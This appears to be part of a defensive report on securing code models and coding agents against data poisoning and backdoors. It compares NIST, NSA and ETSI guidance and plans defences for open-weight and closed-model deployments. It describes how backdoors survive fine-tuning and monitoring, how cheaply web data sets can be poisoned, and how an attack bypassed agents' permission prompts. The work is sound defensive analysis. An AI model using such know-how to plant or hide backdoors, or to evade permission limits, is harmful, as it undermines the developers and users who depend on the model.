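*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. NIST, the US standards institute, published this taxonomy, which covers the lifecycle stages of attacks, the attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and ways to mitigate attacks. The March 2025 edition is still current. It is meant to inform other standards, and three other documents give more direct instructions.

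NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) covers how organisations build and acquire models. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. It assigns duties to developers, the operators who deploy a system, and whoever controls the data.

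| Stage | NIST | NSA and partners | ETSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Look for signs of poisoning; record known and unknown origins | Check hashes at download; keep a signed history of changes | Record where public data came from, ideally with the address and date |
| Training | Restrict and monitor access to training systems | Clean the data before every run; stop if its record fails a check | Keep training in a separate environment |
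| Acquiring a model | Verify its origin; scan and test it | Ask the developer for assurances about its data | Repeat the evaluations; justify any poorly documented model |
| Release | Provide hashes or signatures | Give evidence that data filters worked | Provide hashes; test security first |
| Use | Log and analyse inputs and outputs (deployment is otherwise out of scope) | Control access; watch for abnormal behaviour | Grant only necessary permissions; keep logs |
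| Updating | Retest after retraining; decide in advance when to roll back | Validate again whenever new data goes in | Test a major update like a new model; be able to restore a good version |

Agents need additional rules because they take actions as well as answer questions. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents in May 2026 and warned that they may gain more privileges than intended, behave in unforeseen ways and leave it unclear who is accountable.

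The documents largely recommend the same measures, but they don't set a standard for how well a defence has to work. NIST gives high priority to analysing data for poisoning and lists anomaly detection and filtering as example methods. A developer could follow this advice by using activation clustering, which did poorly in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor".

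Some of the advice also fits backdoors badly. NSA suggests that when there are only a few poisoned samples, developers can add clean data to outnumber them. This helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments but made little difference in Souly and colleagues'. In the same guidance, NSA treats abrupt changes in performance as a likely sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign that the input data have changed. A well-made backdoor causes neither on ordinary inputs, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. ETSI's advice is closer to the experimental results, since it warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

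### Signatures and records of origin

All three documents rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long, that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A user who downloads 60 gigabytes of weights can therefore check them by comparing their hash with the one the publisher announced.

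If the publisher posts the hash on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature avoids this because the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker would have to steal the private key or persuade the user to trust a different public key.

A provenance record applies the same idea to the history of data and models. For a training sample, it might contain the source, the date of collection, the hash, and every later change with the name of the person who made it. NSA recommends a signed ledger to which people can add entries but in which they can't change old ones without detection. A simple way to build one is to include the previous fingerprint in each new one:

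Hₙ = h(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

where h is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Anyone who edits the fifth entry changes H₅ and every later value. Somebody who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so another party should keep a signed copy of the latest value.

These methods establish that a file is the one the publisher approved, but not that the file is safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into a model by using poisoned code and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. The tampered update to Amazon's extension would also have passed a signature check, because Amazon released it. A signature on Kimi K2.5 could have confirmed to Cursor that the weights came from Moonshot, but not what data they were trained on.

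For data from the open web, a hash is useful only if a trusted person has seen the original. Some published data sets consist of links, and an attacker who buys an expired domain can change what a link leads to. According to the NSA, controlling enough of such a data set to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. A hash made when the curator compiled the list would expose the change. But when a developer's crawler collects a page for the first time, it has no earlier version to compare it with. A project that contained poison from the start will have a correct hash and an accurate record of its origin.

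Records of origin are most useful after somebody discovers an attack. Suppose a code-hosting site reports that one account has been publishing poisoned projects for six months. A developer with good records can list the training runs that used files from that account. A developer without records would have to search for copies of the files or treat every recent model as suspect. Even with records, the developer still has to retrain or repair the affected models, because removing the files from the data doesn't remove their effect from a trained model. NIST also points out that tracking has limits, because a model's weights exist only after training, and a developer can't trace them back to the data as easily as a compiled program to its source code.

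### Designing the defence for an open-weight model

Suppose a payments company with 200 programmers wants a coding agent that knows its internal libraries. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 40,000 samples from its own repositories and 10,000 from public projects, and runs the result on its own servers. Under ETSI's definitions, the company is both a developer and an operator because it adapts the model and deploys it.

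The table lists one set of checks for each point in the lifecycle. The costs are rough estimates for a company of this size.

| What to check | Owner | Access needed | Cost | Main remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloaded model | Security team | Model files, publisher's public key | Hours per model | A backdoor from the publisher's own training |
| Fine-tuning data | Data team | All samples and their history | Days at first, hours per update | Poison that looks like normal code |
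| Training run | Machine-learning team | Training code and servers | Small, unless the team changes the loss function | Backdoors already in the base model |
| Finished model | Machine-learning team, outside testers | The model; weights for some tests | Days per version, plus one extra training run | Triggers that nobody tried |
| Inputs and tools | Platform team | Control of the agent's environment | Weeks to set up, then maintenance | Harm through permitted actions |
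| Generated code | Maintainers of each project | Source code, build system | Minutes of computing per change, hours of review per week | Flaws that no rule describes |
| Updates | One named release manager | Old versions, logs, test results | Most of the above again | Damage before anyone notices |

The security team verifies the downloaded model's signature, accepts only file formats that can't run code, and first loads the model on a machine without network access. If the model needs extra code from the publisher, someone has to read that code too. These steps would have stopped the malicious files on Hugging Face, but they would not stop an attack like the one on public encoders, in which fine-tuning on clean data still produced a backdoored model. The team can reduce that risk by choosing a publisher who documents the training data, but can't eliminate it.

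Public samples are the easiest part of the data for an outsider to poison, and there are few enough of them that the team could limit each account to five. To place 50 poisoned samples, an attacker would then need at least ten accounts with samples in the selection. This limit doesn't depend on recognising the trigger, so it also works against poison that looks natural, but an attacker who creates accounts automatically can get around it. The company could also leave out public code, since the base model has probably seen plenty of it.

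The internal samples carry a different risk, because all 200 programmers will use a model that may have memorised parts of repositories that some of them may not be allowed to see. NIST suggests considering whether to limit a model trained on sensitive data to people who already have access to that data. It is simpler to remove secrets from the training data and leave out the most restricted repositories.

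The team records the hash of the data set when it approves the data and checks it again when training starts, so that nobody can add samples in between unnoticed. It should avoid very small batches, which made sparse poison far more effective in experiments by Wang and colleagues. A special loss function such as DeCE takes more work, because the team would have to tune it for its own model.

Ordinary security tests of the finished model can limit the plausible rate of insecure answers, but only for requests like those tested. If the model gives an insecure answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 3,000 tests without an insecure answer, the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1% for similar requests. But if none of those requests contained a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor could still work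 every time the trigger appears.

The team would learn more about its own defences from a drill. It could add 50 samples containing a harmless backdoor to a copy of the original data. The backdoor might, for example, make the model write a certain comment whenever a certain variable name appears. The team would then run the usual filter and training, measure how often the backdoor works, and delete the drill model. If the backdoor survives, a similar attack would probably survive too. If it doesn't, the result holds only for that kind of trigger, so the team should vary the trigger between drills. ETSI also recommends independent testers, who could design the drill without telling the data team what to look for.

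**Inputs and tools.** The company runs the model itself, so it could add an input check such as CodePurify. But the tests of CodePurify did not cover agents, which may read dozens of files for one task. Restricting the agent's permissions is a better use of the money, because it limits the damage whether the cause is a backdoor, a hidden instruction or a mistake.

The agent could work on a copy of one repository in an isolated environment, without passwords for live systems. It could reach an internal server for software packages but not the open internet, and it could propose changes but not merge them. If a documentation file contained an instruction to send private code to a stranger, the agent would have no direct way to do so. The operating system and the network have to enforce these limits, because the Nx attack bypassed the agents' own permission prompts.

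An agent can still do harm within its permissions. It needs to write code, so it can write bad code. It may also put private information into a proposed change that more people can read than the original file. Each extra permission increases the harm it can do, and programmers will ask for more permissions because a restricted agent can do less.

A scanner should check every code change the agent proposes before a person reviews it. In Improta's study, Semgrep found 35 of 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean ones. If these rates hold for an agent that proposes 1,000 changes a week, ten of them with a planted flaw, the scanner will catch about six of the flaws and raise 69 false alarms. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take the maintainers just under six hours a week to check. The other four flaws would reach ordinary code review, and the developer study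 gives little reason to expect reviewers to find them all.

The company should scan the model's output with a different scanner from the one it used on the training data, or at least with different rules. If the data team has removed every sample that Semgrep flags, any poisoned samples that get through contain only flaws that Semgrep doesn't recognise. A model trained on them will tend to write the same kind of flaw, and a second scan with the same rules will miss it. Secure defaults also help. If the internal database library rejects unsafe queries, neither the model nor a hurried programmer can easily write them.

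A new base model, new training data or a new set of tools can invalidate earlier test results. A repair may disappear when the team fine-tunes the model again, and a new tool can turn a harmless instruction into a harmful one. The release manager should therefore have the right to block an update until someone repeats the relevant tests, and should keep the last good version ready.

Going back to that version doesn't fix the code that the bad model has already written. If the company discovers a backdoor after six weeks, the agent may have proposed 6,000 changes by then. Labelling each change with the version of the model that wrote it would let the maintainers find those changes and scan them again with a rule for the new flaw. The label takes almost no effort to add when the change is made, but it is very hard to reconstruct later.

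If the company can't afford everything at once, it should begin with the signature check, the agent's permissions and the scanner. These cost little compared with the harm they can prevent, and they don't require the team to guess what a trigger looks like. The training drill and limits on public data could follow. Methods that search the weights for triggers would come last, because most of the evidence for them comes from classifiers.

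### A firm that can only call a closed model

A competitor that buys access to a closed model cannot verify or repair the weights, filter the training data or control the loss function. The provider has to do this work, and the customer can only ask about it.

The NSA recommends asking for a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. A provider can honestly give this certification after a poor search, because it covers only known material. A customer learns more by asking which filters the provider used, how much planted poison those filters caught in tests, and how soon the provider would report a problem, though a small customer may not get an answer.

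The closed model removes some risks. The customer can't download a tampered copy, and a large provider may be better at guarding its systems than a payments company. But the customer sends its code to an outsider and should find out whether the provider stores it or trains on it.

The competitor can still use the checks around the model. Like the first company, it can isolate the agent, restrict its permissions, scan its code and label its changes. It can also run the same 3,000 security tests, although it pays for each request. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the competitor can filter its own samples and perhaps run a drill, provided the terms of service allow it.

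Updates are harder to manage because the provider decides when they happen. ETSI recommends that developers give operators preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on one version while testing the next. The competitor should insist on this in its contract, and on a minimum notice period. Once the provider retires the old version, the customer can no longer fall back on it and needs either a second provider or a way for its programmers to work without the agent.
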